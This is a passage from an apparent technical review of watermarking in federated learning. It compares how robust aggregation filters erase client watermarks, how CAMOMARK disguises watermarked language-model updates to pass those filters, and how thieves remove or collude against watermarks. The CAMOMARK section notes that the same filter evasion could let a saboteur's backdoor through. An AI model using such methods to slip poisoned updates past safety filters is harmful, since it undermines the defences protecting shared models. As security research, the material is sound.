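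In this test, a client that missed a round would have come back a few rounds later. The experiment doesn't cover the much harder case of a phone that takes part once in a thousand rounds.

Strong privacy noise damaged the model before it damaged the watermarks. Watermark detection fell only a little while accuracy remained above 85%. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.003, both were high. The standard deviation alone doesn't show how much privacy the clients gained.

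Uneven data also hurt the model more than the watermark. When Li and colleagues made the clients' data much more uneven than in the AlexNet results given earlier, accuracy with 50 bits per client fell from 89.76% to 82.30%. Every message bit remained readable, and the model still recognised over 99% of the triggers. It makes sense that the messages survived, because a client can embed the same bits whatever its data contains.

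*FLClear* examined another source of variation, the rule that the server uses to combine the models. Besides federated averaging, the researchers tested four alternatives:

- FedProx discourages local models from moving far from the global one.
- FedPAQ compresses the updates.
- FedADAM adapts the server's step sizes.
- SCAFFOLD corrects for clients whose data pulls the model in different directions.

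With all five aggregation rules, watermarked models learned their main task almost exactly as unmarked ones did. The reconstructed pictures had a structural similarity of at least 0.973 on MNIST. For colour pictures on CIFAR-100, FedPAQ and FedADAM gave a mean squared error of 0.005, or a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. These results are encouraging for FLClear, but none of the five rules is designed to reject malicious contributions.

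### Why a security filter can mistake a watermark for an attack

Robust aggregation limits the influence of clients whose contributions differ from the rest. Suppose five clients return the values 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.70 for one weight, and the last client has raised it to plant a watermark. Plain averaging gives 0.54. Three common alternatives work as follows:

- The **median** takes the middle value of each weight, here 0.50, and the watermark's push disappears.
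- The **trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest values and averages the others. The result is 0.503, so almost nothing of the push remains.
- **Krum** compares whole updates. It measures how far each one is from its nearest neighbours and keeps the single update with the smallest total distance. Multi-Krum averages several of the best-placed updates.

A trigger set is especially likely to look suspicious, because a client embeds it the same way an attacker plants a backdoor. Both train the model to give answers that the other clients' data doesn't support, and the server can't tell from the updates whether the purpose is to watermark the model or to attack it.

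*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tests these rules against a malicious backdoor with four clients. The backdoor worked 94.9% of the time under plain averaging, 49.8% under the median or trimmed mean (which are identical for four clients), and 6.4% under Krum. Krum is particularly damaging to client watermarks because it uses only one client's update per round and discards the rest, whether or not they look suspicious.

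These filters can also harm honest clients without watermarks. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) argues that they assume clients have similar data, which is usually false in federated learning, and that they make the global model noticeably worse. A filter could discard an update from a hospital with unusual patients because, like a saboteur's, it differs from the others. Krum also creates a privacy risk, because it selects a single client's model, from which someone could partly reconstruct that client's training data.

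Li and colleagues tested FedIPR with three robust rules, including Bulyan, which combines selection like Krum's with trimming. Ten clients trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, each with 80 triggers or 80 bits:

| Aggregation rule | Triggers recognised | Message bits read |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.82% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.82% | 100% |
| Bulyan | 68.67% | 98.75% |
| Trimmed mean | 63.25% | 97.50% |

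The messages survived almost intact, possibly because they occupy only a few hundred scale parameters and so add little to the distances that Krum measures. The triggers survived much less well, though even 63.25% is far above what an unrelated model would score by guessing.

The trigger rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of 80, so they must be averages over clients or repeated runs. One client could have lost most of its triggers while others kept nearly all of theirs. Several clients also embedded watermarks at the same time, which would make a marked update less unusual. If only one client embedded a watermark, that watermark might survive less well.

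### Watermarked text and "radioactivity"

Clients who fine-tune a language model can hide a subtler watermark in the wording of their training text. It needs no wrong labels, so it might pass a filter more easily. Huang, Shao and Baluta tested this in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (October 2025) by checking the global model's predictions for radioactivity, the trace that such text leaves.

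The main method they tested, KGW+, works like this:

1. A client has a language model write new answers or passages to replace its original training text.
2. Before the language model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding few words determine a "green" list, which contains part of the vocabulary. The generator raises the scores of green words by an amount $\delta$, so it chooses them more often.
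3. The client trains its local model on this text, and the server combines the local models as usual.
4. After training, the client runs the global model on the watermarked text and counts how often the model predicts a green word.

If the green list always contains a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, a model that has never learned from the text should predict about $\gamma N$ green words in $N$ predictions. The client measures the excess with

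$$z = \frac{S - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $S$ is the number of green predictions. For example, with a quarter of the vocabulary on the list and 1,000 predictions, chance would give about 250 green words. A count of 300 gives $z = 3.65$, which an untrained model would reach about once in 7,600 tests. That probability is the p-value, so a smaller p-value is stronger evidence.

The researchers simulated 30 clients with equal amounts of similar data, and all of them took part in every round. The clients trained small Pythia models on C4, a collection of web text, and Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. Two of the clients used text watermarked with the same key.

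Under plain averaging, the watermark was clearly detectable in the 160- and 410-million-parameter models but weaker in a 70-million-parameter model, where the p-value on C4 was 0.17. When nine of the 30 clients used watermarked text, the p-value for the 160-million-parameter model on C4 fell from about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-14}$.

Some text watermarks failed. KTH-ITS, which preserves the generator's normal word probabilities, left no detectable trace even under plain averaging. Detection of another watermark, which replaces characters with lookalikes, was also not statistically significant.

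### A server that filters out the watermark

The researchers then assumed that the server tries to hide which data it used. It follows the training protocol but replaces plain averaging with RandEigen, a robust aggregation rule. A server could openly adopt such a rule to protect against malicious clients.

RandEigen finds the direction in which the clients' updates vary most and removes the outliers along it, repeating this until the remaining variation stabilizes. It uses random lower-dimensional projections of the updates to reduce computation.

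Its advantage over simpler rules comes from looking at many weights together. Suppose a watermark shifts each of a million weights by 0.001. Each shift may be too small to notice, but together they move the update by a distance of $0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$. A strong robust aggregator limits the effect of such combined shifts:

$$\lVert \mathrm{AGG}(U) - \mu_C \rVert_2 \le \beta\,\lVert \Sigma_C \rVert_2^{1/2}$$

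The left side is the distance between the server's result, $\mathrm{AGG}(U)$, and the average of the ordinary updates, $\mu_C$. On the right, $\lVert \Sigma_C \rVert_2$ is the largest variance of the ordinary updates in any direction. The factor $\beta$ can grow with the square root of the number of weights for rules such as the median, but it doesn't depend on the size of the model for a strong aggregator.

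With two watermarking clients, the p-values were:

| Model and training text | Plain averaging | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, C4 | $1.27 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410M, C4 | $2.41 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.613 |
| Pythia-160M, Alpaca | $1.59 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.231 |
| Pythia-410M, Alpaca | $4.96 \times 10^{-24}$ | 0.282 |

The filter removed all useful evidence. Raising the share of watermarking clients to 30% still gave a p-value of 0.733. At that share, only 9.9% of the watermarking clients' contributions passed the filter, averaged over the model's layers.

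About half of the contributions that RandEigen removed came from clients without watermarks. With nine watermarking clients, it also discarded the contributions of roughly eight of the 21 others. The model's loss rose by only 0.34% at most, but the clients all had similar data, so the remaining contributions could easily make up for the discarded ones.

### Why a stronger watermark is easier to remove

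RandEigen could have been reacting to machine-written text rather than to the watermark. To check, the researchers gave the ordinary clients machine-written text as well and varied $\delta$, the strength of the watermark:

| Strength $\delta$ | p-value, plain averaging | p-value, RandEigen | Watermarking clients that escaped the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.268 | 0.201 | 60.2% |
| 1 | $1.08 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.370 | 21.6% |
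| 3 | $1.01 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.274 | 1.0% |
| 5 | $3.36 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.788 | 0.7% |

Most of these clients escaped detection without a watermark ($\delta = 0$), but almost none did at a strength of 3, so the watermark alone was enough to expose them. When the ordinary clients used human text, using machine-written text was enough to expose these clients even without a watermark, and only 0.7% escaped.

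This is the conflict between radioactivity and robustness in the paper's title. A strong watermark leaves clear traces in a model but makes the client's updates easier to spot. Lowering the strength means the updates are filtered out less often, but at a strength of 1, the part that survived was still too faint to detect. Even under plain averaging, increasing the strength beyond a certain point doesn't help, because the text becomes less coherent and harder to learn from.

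The researchers also describe a trade-off between watermarking and the model's usefulness, but the evidence is weak. When the watermarked share rose from zero to 30%, the loss increased only from 3.156 to 3.161, and the model's scores on two other tests improved slightly.

The main result is more convincing, though its scope is limited. The experiments used one model family, one strong filter and similar data for all clients, and the server knew what fraction of clients used watermarks. The result doesn't depend on the server's motives, because an honest server that ran RandEigen to stop saboteurs would erase the same watermarks by accident.

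### CAMOMARK: a watermark that blends in

A year later, the same researchers proposed CAMOMARK as a way around the conflict (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026, *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*). It aims for a small push in a consistent direction each round, which should look ordinary on its own but adds up over many rounds.

Each watermarking client keeps a second model, trained on its original human-written text, to estimate what an ordinary update looks like. The client leaves the watermarked words unchanged but adjusts their embeddings to make its update resemble an ordinary one. It keeps the embeddings close to their original values so that the model still learns the watermark.

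The experiments again used 30 clients. Two of them watermarked their text, but each now had its own key and tested for its own watermark. The other 28 trained on human-written text. The researchers used three models, Pythia (410 million parameters), Qwen (600 million) and LLaMA (1 billion), and trained small add-on modules instead of the full models. Training lasted 300 rounds on Alpaca and 150 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

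The table compares ordinary KGW+ with CAMOMARK. Filtering and No-Regret, two other strong aggregators, can't achieve their theoretical guarantees in practice on models this large. The p-values are medians over the watermarking clients.

| Data and model | KGW+, plain averaging | KGW+, Filtering | KGW+, No-Regret | KGW+, RandEigen | CAMOMARK, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Pythia | $2.44 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8.98 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.66 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.406 | 0.0169 |
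| Alpaca, Qwen | $8.76 \times 10^{-60}$ | $5.27 \times 10^{-27}$ | $5.51 \times 10^{-43}$ | 0.385 | 0.0182 |
| Alpaca, LLaMA | $1.44 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.00 \times 10^{-3}$ | $8.90 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.818 | 0.0036 |
| OpenWebText, Pythia | $8.18 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.39 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.81 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.843 | 0.0387 |
| OpenWebText, Qwen | $7.42 \times 10^{-48}$ | $1.04 \times 10^{-33}$ | $9.15 \times 10^{-44}$ | 0.408 | 0.0190 |
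| OpenWebText, LLaMA | $2.72 \times 10^{-13}$ | $1.98 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.509 | 0.0461 |

CAMOMARK met the researchers' threshold of 0.05 in all six cases. That threshold is lenient for an accusation of theft, since one in 20 models that were not stolen would also meet it.

The medians also don't show the large differences between clients. On Alpaca with Qwen, one client's p-value was $1.49 \times 10^{-7}$. With two clients, the median is the midpoint between their p-values, so the other client's would have been about 0.036.

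Clients get much stronger evidence if they pool their keys and texts for a joint test. With two clients on Alpaca, the joint p-values were $7.70 \times 10^{-4}$ for Pythia, $4.86 \times 10^{-7}$ for Qwen and $3.28 \times 10^{-5}$ for LLaMA. With four clients, Qwen's fell to $5.11 \times 10^{-11}$. Adding clients didn't always help, as Pythia missed the threshold with three ($p = 0.104$). Clients also give up some of their independence by pooling.

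Simpler ways of disguising a watermarked update were unreliable. Blending it with an ordinary update met the threshold only for Qwen on Alpaca. CAMOMARK also failed without the second model. Its updates passed the filter more often until about round 50, then less often as the client's estimate of an ordinary update became less accurate.

### What CAMOMARK costs

Huang and colleagues conclude that CAMOMARK does not harm the model's usefulness, and most of their measurements support this. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6% compared with ordinary training. In five of the six cases, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

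The exception is Qwen on Alpaca, where accuracy fell from 34.9% to 27.9%. MMLU questions normally have four options, so 27.9% is close to guessing. The researchers attribute CAMOMARK's generally worse results to RandEigen removing useful updates. But ordinary KGW+ scored 33.2% with the same filter, so filtering alone doesn't explain the whole drop. Random variation might explain part of the drop, since KGW+ under plain averaging scored 38.1%, higher than the model without a watermark. Repeated runs would help show whether it does.

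Clients also have to do more work, because they must train the second model and adjust the embeddings every five or ten rounds.

### How uneven data changes the picture

Most of these experiments gave the clients similar data, which makes outliers easy to find. Huang and colleagues also tested Pythia with a different mixture of Alpaca and OpenWebText for each client. The server blended each update with its nearest neighbours, then applied Multi-Krum.

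CAMOMARK's p-values were $8.61 \times 10^{-5}$ with very uneven data, $4.38 \times 10^{-3}$ with moderately uneven data and 0.01 with fairly even data. A watermarked update stands out less when ordinary updates vary more. Ordinary KGW+ failed at all three levels, with p-values between 0.282 and 0.544, so RandEigen isn't the only filter that can remove a text watermark.

RandEigen, the filter most dangerous to watermarks, did badly on uneven data. In some rounds it removed every client's update, leaving the server with nothing to combine. It may therefore be unusable in many real federations, at least in its present form.

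### Combining client watermarks with protection from saboteurs

Together, the two studies show that text watermarks can survive plain averaging and that a strong filter can erase them. CAMOMARK shows that a watermark can be made to pass such a filter, but the evidence for a single client then becomes much weaker. Both studies come from the same team and use models of at most 1 billion parameters, so independent tests on larger models would be valuable.

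The right choice depends partly on how much the clients trust one another. Five hospitals bound by a contract may not need a filter against sabotage. They could use secure aggregation, which would still dilute their private watermarks but would keep the server from selectively removing them. But the server also couldn't single out a saboteur's update.

A project open to thousands of phones needs more protection from malicious clients. The simplest solution is for the server to filter the updates and then embed a watermark, as WAFFLE allows, if the clients accept the server's claim to the model. A watermark that all clients embed in the same way should also pass a filter. In the earlier example, if all five clients raise the weight by 0.20, the median also rises by 0.20. This shared watermark would protect the group's claim but not show what any one client contributed.

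Clients who want private watermarks when the server filters updates have two main options. They can use FedIPR's bit messages, which did well with Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean but still need to be tested against RandEigen. For language models, they could use CAMOMARK and agree in advance to pool their evidence in a dispute.

However, CAMOMARK works by getting past a security filter, which a saboteur would also want to do. The experiments planted only a harmless preference for certain words, so they don't show whether harmful behaviour could get through the same way. A federation should test this before relying on the filter for safety.

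Clients can also test each new global model for their own watermarks during training instead of waiting for a theft. If a watermark disappears, the client can't tell whether the server is hostile or just running a standard filter, but it can raise the problem or leave before contributing more work.

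## Whether thieves can remove the watermark, alone or together

A thief who suspects a watermark can try to destroy it before using or selling the model. The attack succeeds only if the model stays useful, since replacing every weight with a random number would erase any watermark but leave the model worthless. Tekgul and colleagues count an attack as successful if the watermark falls below the level needed to prove ownership and the model loses less than five percentage points of accuracy.

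Sakhnovych uses the same rule but calls the limits somewhat arbitrary. A five-point drop in accuracy from 99% to 94% means a digit recogniser makes six times as many mistakes, while a drop from 87% to 82% means a CIFAR-10 model makes only about 1.4 times as many. The attack also has to require fewer resources than training a new model, so the outcome depends heavily on how much data the thief has.

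### How the attacks work

- Fine-tuning continues training on the thief's own data. This data contains no triggers, so the model may forget them.
- Pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. It can destroy a watermark stored in capacity that the main task doesn't need.
- Quantization stores each weight less precisely. With 4 bits, a weight can take at most 16 values. If the largest weight is 0.70, the values might be 0.10 apart, and 0.34 would become 0.30.
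- Overwriting embeds a new watermark in the stolen model, which may displace the old one.
- Trigger reconstruction starts with a random image and adjusts its pixels until the model assigns it to a chosen class. The thief hopes the result resembles a trigger, gives it a different label and trains the model on it.
- Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the stolen model's answers. The student starts with its own weights, so it copies the model's behaviour but not its parameters.

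Pruning and quantization need no data, while fine-tuning and distillation work best with data similar to the training data. The studies below focus on attacks other than overwriting.

### WAFFLE's tests in 2020

Tekgul and colleagues gave each of 100 clients 1% of the training data and let growing groups of thieves pool theirs. They report the smallest share of clients that defeated the watermark:

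| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50% | 50% |
| Pruning followed by fine-tuning | 40% | 40% |
| Trigger reconstruction | 40% | 10% |
| Refusing verification queries | – | 50% |

One client achieved almost nothing by fine-tuning. After 100 passes over its data, two CIFAR-10 models still recognised 99.8% and 96.2% of the triggers.

To reconstruct the triggers, the researchers used Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patterns that make a model assign any picture to a particular class. It found nothing suspicious in the MNIST models. On CIFAR-10 it detected a watermark but flagged at most three of the ten affected classes, and its reconstructed patterns looked nothing like the real ones. The researchers therefore helped the thief by revealing that every class had its own pattern.

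With that help, even one client could push the CIFAR-10 watermark below the 47% threshold, but the model lost about ten points of accuracy. More data mainly helped the thieves keep the model accurate:

| Colluding clients | 1 local pass per round | 5 local passes | 10 local passes | 20 local passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 75.9% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
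| 10 | 80.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 78.4% |
| 20 | 79.3% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| 40 | 83.3% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 81.5% |

Ten clients stayed within the five-point limit in only two of the four cases, with 0.2 and 0.1 points to spare. The 10% figure is therefore borderline, and a stricter accuracy limit would make the watermark look much stronger.

Tekgul and colleagues argue that creating fake clients doesn't help with these attacks, because their success depends on the amount and variety of data. They also consider pooling data impractical, since thieves would have to show one another sensitive data. The second argument is more convincing for phone users who don't know each other than for a company that controls several clients.

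### A thief who refuses the test

A thief who sells access to a stolen model online can leave the watermark in place and refuse to answer the owner's queries. WAFFLE's triggers are patterned noise that looks nothing like ordinary pictures, so Tekgul and colleagues trained a detector to recognise them. Because they assumed the thief had no real triggers, they used unrelated photographs as examples of suspicious input.

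When the clients' data was similar, one client's detector caught 64% of the triggers and wrongly flagged only 0.8% of ordinary pictures. At most 36 of the 100 triggers would reach the model, too few to produce the 47 matches required. If the service gave random answers to the triggers it caught, the owner would get only about 42 matches on average. One client with representative data could therefore prevent verification.

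The 50% figure in the first table comes from a test with uneven data, in which one client's detector flagged 53% of ordinary pictures. A service using it would turn away about half of its customers' requests. The rate fell to 19.7% when ten clients worked together and to 4.8% with 50. Tekgul and colleagues conclude that evasion isn't a concern in realistic federated learning, but a hospital with a broad mix of patients could be closer to the first case.

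### An independent comparison from TU Wien

Sakhnovych's 2024 thesis compared black-box schemes under the same conditions. It covers WAFFLE, FedTracker's gradient correction and triggers embedded by a single client. Twenty clients took part in every round and trained models on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The clients had either similar data or only two classes each.

Sakhnovych used four kinds of trigger and repeated each experiment three times. The attacks targeted WAFFLE models and client-side models in which the watermarking client had scaled up its updates by a factor of 10 or 20. The table counts successful removals across both tasks and both ways of dividing the data. It leaves out one failed WAFFLE model and one client-side model whose watermark was already too weak.

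| Attack and who embedded the watermark | Pure noise | Patterned noise | Abstract pictures | Patterned abstract pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, server | 7 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Pruning, client | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 11 |
| Trigger reconstruction, server | 11 of 11 | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Trigger reconstruction, client | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 11 |
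| Subtracting the watermark, server | 9 of 11 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Pruning counts as successful if any tested level met both limits. A thief without the triggers can't tell which level did, but can keep pruning until accuracy starts to drop.

In the WAFFLE paper, Tekgul and colleagues found that pruning removed the watermark only when 40% of the clients pooled their data. Sakhnovych's results are less reassuring. Pruning without any data removed the patterned-noise watermark from two of three CIFAR-10 models trained on similar data. With 90% of the weights gone, these models still averaged 84.70% accuracy, down from 87.12%, while their accuracy on the watermark triggers was 45.67%.

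The earlier CIFAR-10 models began losing accuracy once Tekgul and colleagues had removed more than half of the network. The pruning method may explain part of the difference. Sakhnovych ranked weights across the whole network, and most of VGG-16's weights are in its last few layers, where many may be unnecessary.

The studies also differ on which triggers are best. Patterned noise was the most resistant to fine-tuning and pruning in Tekgul and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Sakhnovych agrees that patterns help, but found abstract pictures to be a more robust background than noise. The two studies tested different sets of alternatives, so both findings could be right.

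### Subtracting the watermark

The most successful attack on WAFFLE in the thesis is also very simple. If the owner starts with a public pretrained network, a client can compare the public weights with the first model it receives, which already contains the triggers. The difference is the watermark's initial effect, which the client can later subtract from the final model:

$$\theta' = \theta_{final} - \alpha\,(\theta_{marked} - \theta_{start})$$

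Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the public network, 0.36 after the first trigger training and 0.50 in the final model. With $\alpha = 1$, the thief changes the final value to 0.44.

This attack removed the watermark from all 24 CIFAR-10 models. When clients had similar data, a factor of 1.25 reduced average trigger recognition to 40% or less and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points. On MNIST, the attack worked on all 11 models whose clients had similar data but on only one of the 12 whose clients had uneven data. The server had retrained those 12 models the most, which may have moved the watermark to other weights. A thief needs the starting weights to use the attack.

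Saved models also help thieves reconstruct the triggers. WAFFLE's first model has learned the triggers but not the main task, so images reconstructed from it can look much like the triggers. In one MNIST example, a reconstruction for class 3 initially resembled the real trigger but looked like a handwritten 3 from the third round on.

Trigger reconstruction succeeded against 21 of 47 WAFFLE models when it used only the final version of each. Combining images from two saved versions raised the number to between 27 and 32 for every pair that excluded the first version. A client could therefore benefit from saving several versions even without knowing which pair works best.

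Sakhnovych's remedy for poorly marked early models was to raise the trigger target gradually. This also made some attacks with saved models less effective, because thieves no longer received a model that was fully marked but otherwise untrained. However, ordinary trigger reconstruction succeeded slightly more often, against 44 of 95 server- and client-marked models instead of 37.

### Are client-side watermarks harder to remove?

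Client-side watermarks did better than WAFFLE against both attacks Sakhnovych tried on them. After 90% pruning, CIFAR-10 models trained on similar data recognised 73.67% of a client's patterned-noise triggers, compared with 45.67% for WAFFLE. Mixing triggers with real pictures may make the watermark harder to separate from the main task. But Sakhnovych didn't test client-side watermarks against attacks that use saved models.

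A thief may not need to remove a client-side watermark, because the watermark can take many rounds to appear. When the client's updates were not scaled, 23 to 28 of the 50 global models in each CIFAR-10 run with patterned noise and similar data were accurate enough to steal but not marked well enough for proof. Scaling the updates by ten left no such models. On MNIST, three or four remained even with scaling, and with uneven data the scaling made training unstable.

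### The threshold watermark against thieves with more data

In February 2026, Bakr and colleagues reported attacks on their threshold watermark in ResNet-18 models trained by 32 clients. They used the lowest watermark strength, 0.025. The watermark remained detectable, with a $z$-score of at least 4, after the following attacks:

- pruning up to 90% of the weights or whole channels;
- quantization to 8 or 4 bits;
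- 100 passes of fine-tuning on up to 20% of the training data.

Pruning keeps the largest weights, which also count most in the watermark test. Bakr and colleagues didn't retrain the pruned models, so their tests don't show whether the watermark would survive if a thief pruned a model and then retrained it.

In another test, the thief knew the method and had saved every global model. Each of those models had moved slightly along the secret key, so the thief estimated the key by adding up the changes during training. The thief then used adaptive fine-tuning to move the model away from the estimate while trying to keep it accurate. This weakened the watermark faster than ordinary fine-tuning, but the score fell below 4 only when accuracy had also dropped sharply.

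The published formula for this attack may not match the attack the researchers ran. It penalises the size of the estimated key rather than the model's alignment with it, and if the estimate is fixed, that penalty can't affect training. The researchers acknowledge that a thief might find a better way to estimate the key.

Distillation did remove the watermark. Bakr and colleagues trained each student on a mixture of correct labels and the stolen model's answers:

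$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_s/T)\,\|\,\sigma(z_t/T)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(z_s, y)$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the class scores from the student and the stolen model, $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities, and $y$ is the correct label. KL measures the difference between the two models' probabilities, and CE measures the student's error. The researchers weighted both parts equally ($\alpha = 0.5$). They set $T = 3$, which makes the probabilities less extreme and shows more about how the stolen model ranks the wrong classes.

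With less than 20% of the training data, distillation didn't produce an accurate student. If 32 clients have equal amounts of data, seven would need to pool theirs to reach 20%. In a consortium of five hospitals with equal amounts of data, each already has 20%.

Tekgul and colleagues left out a similar attack on WAFFLE, training a substitute model, because it needs more data than the thief they assume has and usually lowers accuracy by more than five points. Their reasoning also assumes that there are many clients, each with little data.

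### What two thieves can do with two copies

Two clients who compare their copies of the global model can locate tracing watermarks, because these differ between copies, but they learn nothing about a shared watermark, which is the same in both.

Suppose an unmarked model has the weights (0.50, 0.30, −0.20, 0.10). Client A's watermark raises the first weight to 0.70, and client B's raises the second to 0.50. Thieves who have both copies can subtract B's from A's to get (0.20, −0.20, 0, 0), which shows them that the watermarks are in the first two weights. They can also average the copies to get (0.60, 0.40, −0.20, 0.10), which leaves each watermark at half strength.

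A white-box test may still identify two thieves who average their copies. Two of FedTracker's random 128-bit fingerprints agree on about 64 bits, and averaging should preserve those. If the other 64 become random, each thief still matches about 96 bits. An innocent client would match that many by chance less than once in 100 million tries. But this calculation assumes the thieves only average their copies, and they could also find the parameters that differ and scramble them.

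Triggers can fail much more abruptly. Suppose A's copy scores "automobile" 0.6 above the next class on a trigger, while B's copy scores it 1.0 below. If the averaged model scored halfway between them, "automobile" would be 0.2 behind and the trigger would fail. Many of both clients' triggers could fail this way at once.

Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, tested watermark removal on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and separate triggers. Averaging two copies of the model damaged the triggers more than any other change they compared, and the model remained accurate. Averaging requires no training data and very little computing power, and one thief can do it alone by joining under two names.

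*FedOT*, which traces image generators through bits hidden in their pictures, is also vulnerable to collusion. Its tracing accuracy fell by 0.216 with two colluders and 0.321 with three. The owner could still use the shared watermark to show that the model came from the project, as expected, since its bits are the same in every copy and averaging doesn't change them.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that TraMark is vulnerable to collusion. Two clients can find the watermark region by subtracting one copy of the model from the other. The server chose that region for its small weights, so the clients could probably replace those weights without harming the model much.

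### Codes that can identify colluders

Researchers at the University of Vigo have adapted Tardos codes, an older method, to this problem. They applied the codes to triggers in 2023, extended the work to federated learning in 2024 and published a further version in 2025. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues describe these as proof-of-concept studies, limited to a shallow network and handwritten digits.

All clients share one set of triggers, but each client's copy learns its own random label for every trigger. If thieves average their copies, the resulting model should answer each trigger with one of their labels. The owner queries the model and gives every client a suspicion score. If a fraction $p$ of clients was expected to receive the label the model returns, the score changes by

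$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \ \text{ for a match,} \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

A match on a rare label is stronger evidence than a match on a common one. With $p = 0.1$, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent client matches one time in ten, so its expected score stays at zero.

Suppose clients A and B average their copies, and their labels differ on all 100 triggers. If the model returns A's label half the time and B's label the other half, each client scores about 50 × 3 − 50 × 1/3 = 133. The owner can accuse a client whose score exceeds

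$$Z = \frac{L}{3\sqrt{\tau}} + \sqrt{\frac{L^2}{9\tau} + 2tL}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $t$ is the number of queries, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted chance of a false accusation and $\tau$ is the smallest label probability the code allows. With a one-in-a-million limit and $\tau = 0.01$, the threshold after 100 queries is about 116, so the owner can accuse both.

With three thieves, each label appears only a third of the time, and each thief scores about 78 after 100 queries. The owner would need about 165 queries, compared with about 85 for two thieves.

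### BlackCATT: training for collusion in advance

Tardos codes fail if the averaged model returns a label that belongs to neither thief, which happens often in deep networks. BlackCATT therefore has the server simulate collusion during training. It averages pairs of clients' copies and adjusts them so that the result gives one of the two clients' labels. For client $j$, the extra loss is

$$L_j^{CA} = \sum_m \min\big(\mathrm{CE}(W_j, \theta_{jm}),\ \mathrm{CE}(W_m, \theta_{jm})\big), \qquad \theta_{jm} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_j + \theta_m)$$

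where $W_j$ contains the triggers with client $j$'s labels, and CE measures how badly the averaged model reproduces them. The minimum means that matching either client is enough.

The server also adjusts the trigger images so that small differences between copies can produce different labels. For networks with batch normalisation, it adds unrelated images, such as paintings, and trains the copies to respond to them in the same way. This helps keep clients' updates compatible even though their copies differ.

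The main experiments used 250 triggers and 20 clients with similar data. When two clients averaged their copies after 1,500 rounds, BlackCATT traced at least one of them in all 100 trials, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With five thieves, it succeeded every time on CIFAR-100 but traced none of them in 54% of the CIFAR-10 trials. When thieves also pruned the averaged model and fine-tuned it on their combined data, detection remained likely with up to three thieves on CIFAR-10 and up to four on CIFAR-100.

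Thieves can be harder to detect if they steal an earlier copy of the model. On CIFAR-100, the model was 68.9% accurate at round 250 and 70.2% accurate at round 1,500. When pairs of thieves used the round-250 model, the final triggers missed them in 72% of trials, while the triggers from round 250 missed them in only 8%. The server should therefore keep old trigger sets, though this doesn't completely solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, even the round-250 triggers missed 63% of pairs using the model from that round.

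Changing the triggers during training also weakens the mathematical guarantee against false accusations, which assumes that triggers and labels are independent. With the limit on false accusations relaxed to 10%, the researchers measured a rate of 8.4% on unrelated models and at most 4.2% for innocent clients after a real leak. With the limit set at one in a million, they found no false accusations but ran far too few tests to confirm a rate that low.

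BlackCATT also needs a fully trusted server. Its default triggers start as noise, which a thief might learn to refuse, and more natural triggers worked less well. The researchers haven't yet tested BlackCATT on uneven data or on models that generate text or images.

### Which thieves each scheme withstands

The answer depends on the thief's data, but for tracing watermarks the number of copies can matter more.

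| Scheme | Thief with little or no data | Thief or group with about a tenth of the data | Thief or group with a fifth or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAFFLE with patterned noise | Withstands fine-tuning, but often not the TU Wien attacks | May fail | Increasingly likely to fail |
| Scaled client watermark with patterned noise | Mostly withstands the two attacks tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Threshold watermark | Withstands pruning and quantization | Withstands fine-tuning | Withstands fine-tuning at 20%, but distillation can remove it |
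| Separate triggers for each client | Fails if two clients average their copies | Fails in the same way | Fails in the same way |
| BlackCATT | Withstands two clients averaging their final copies | Usually traces two clients, even after pruning and fine-tuning | Usually traces four clients on CIFAR-100, but is weaker on CIFAR-10 |

For a phone company whose users each have very little data, the threshold watermark resisted removal best, but the company must be able to inspect the stolen model's weights. WAFFLE can be checked through an online service, but the company should avoid starting from a public model that clients can use for subtraction. BlackCATT is a better choice if the company also wants to identify the leaker and can maintain a separate copy for each client. Its experiments covered at most 60 clients, far fewer than a typical phone project.

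The problem is harder for the five hospitals, because any one of them may have enough data to distil a useful model without the threshold watermark. BlackCATT reports more encouraging results against four colluders who together have a fifth of the data, but those results don't include distillation.

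## Whether the watermark proves ownership to others

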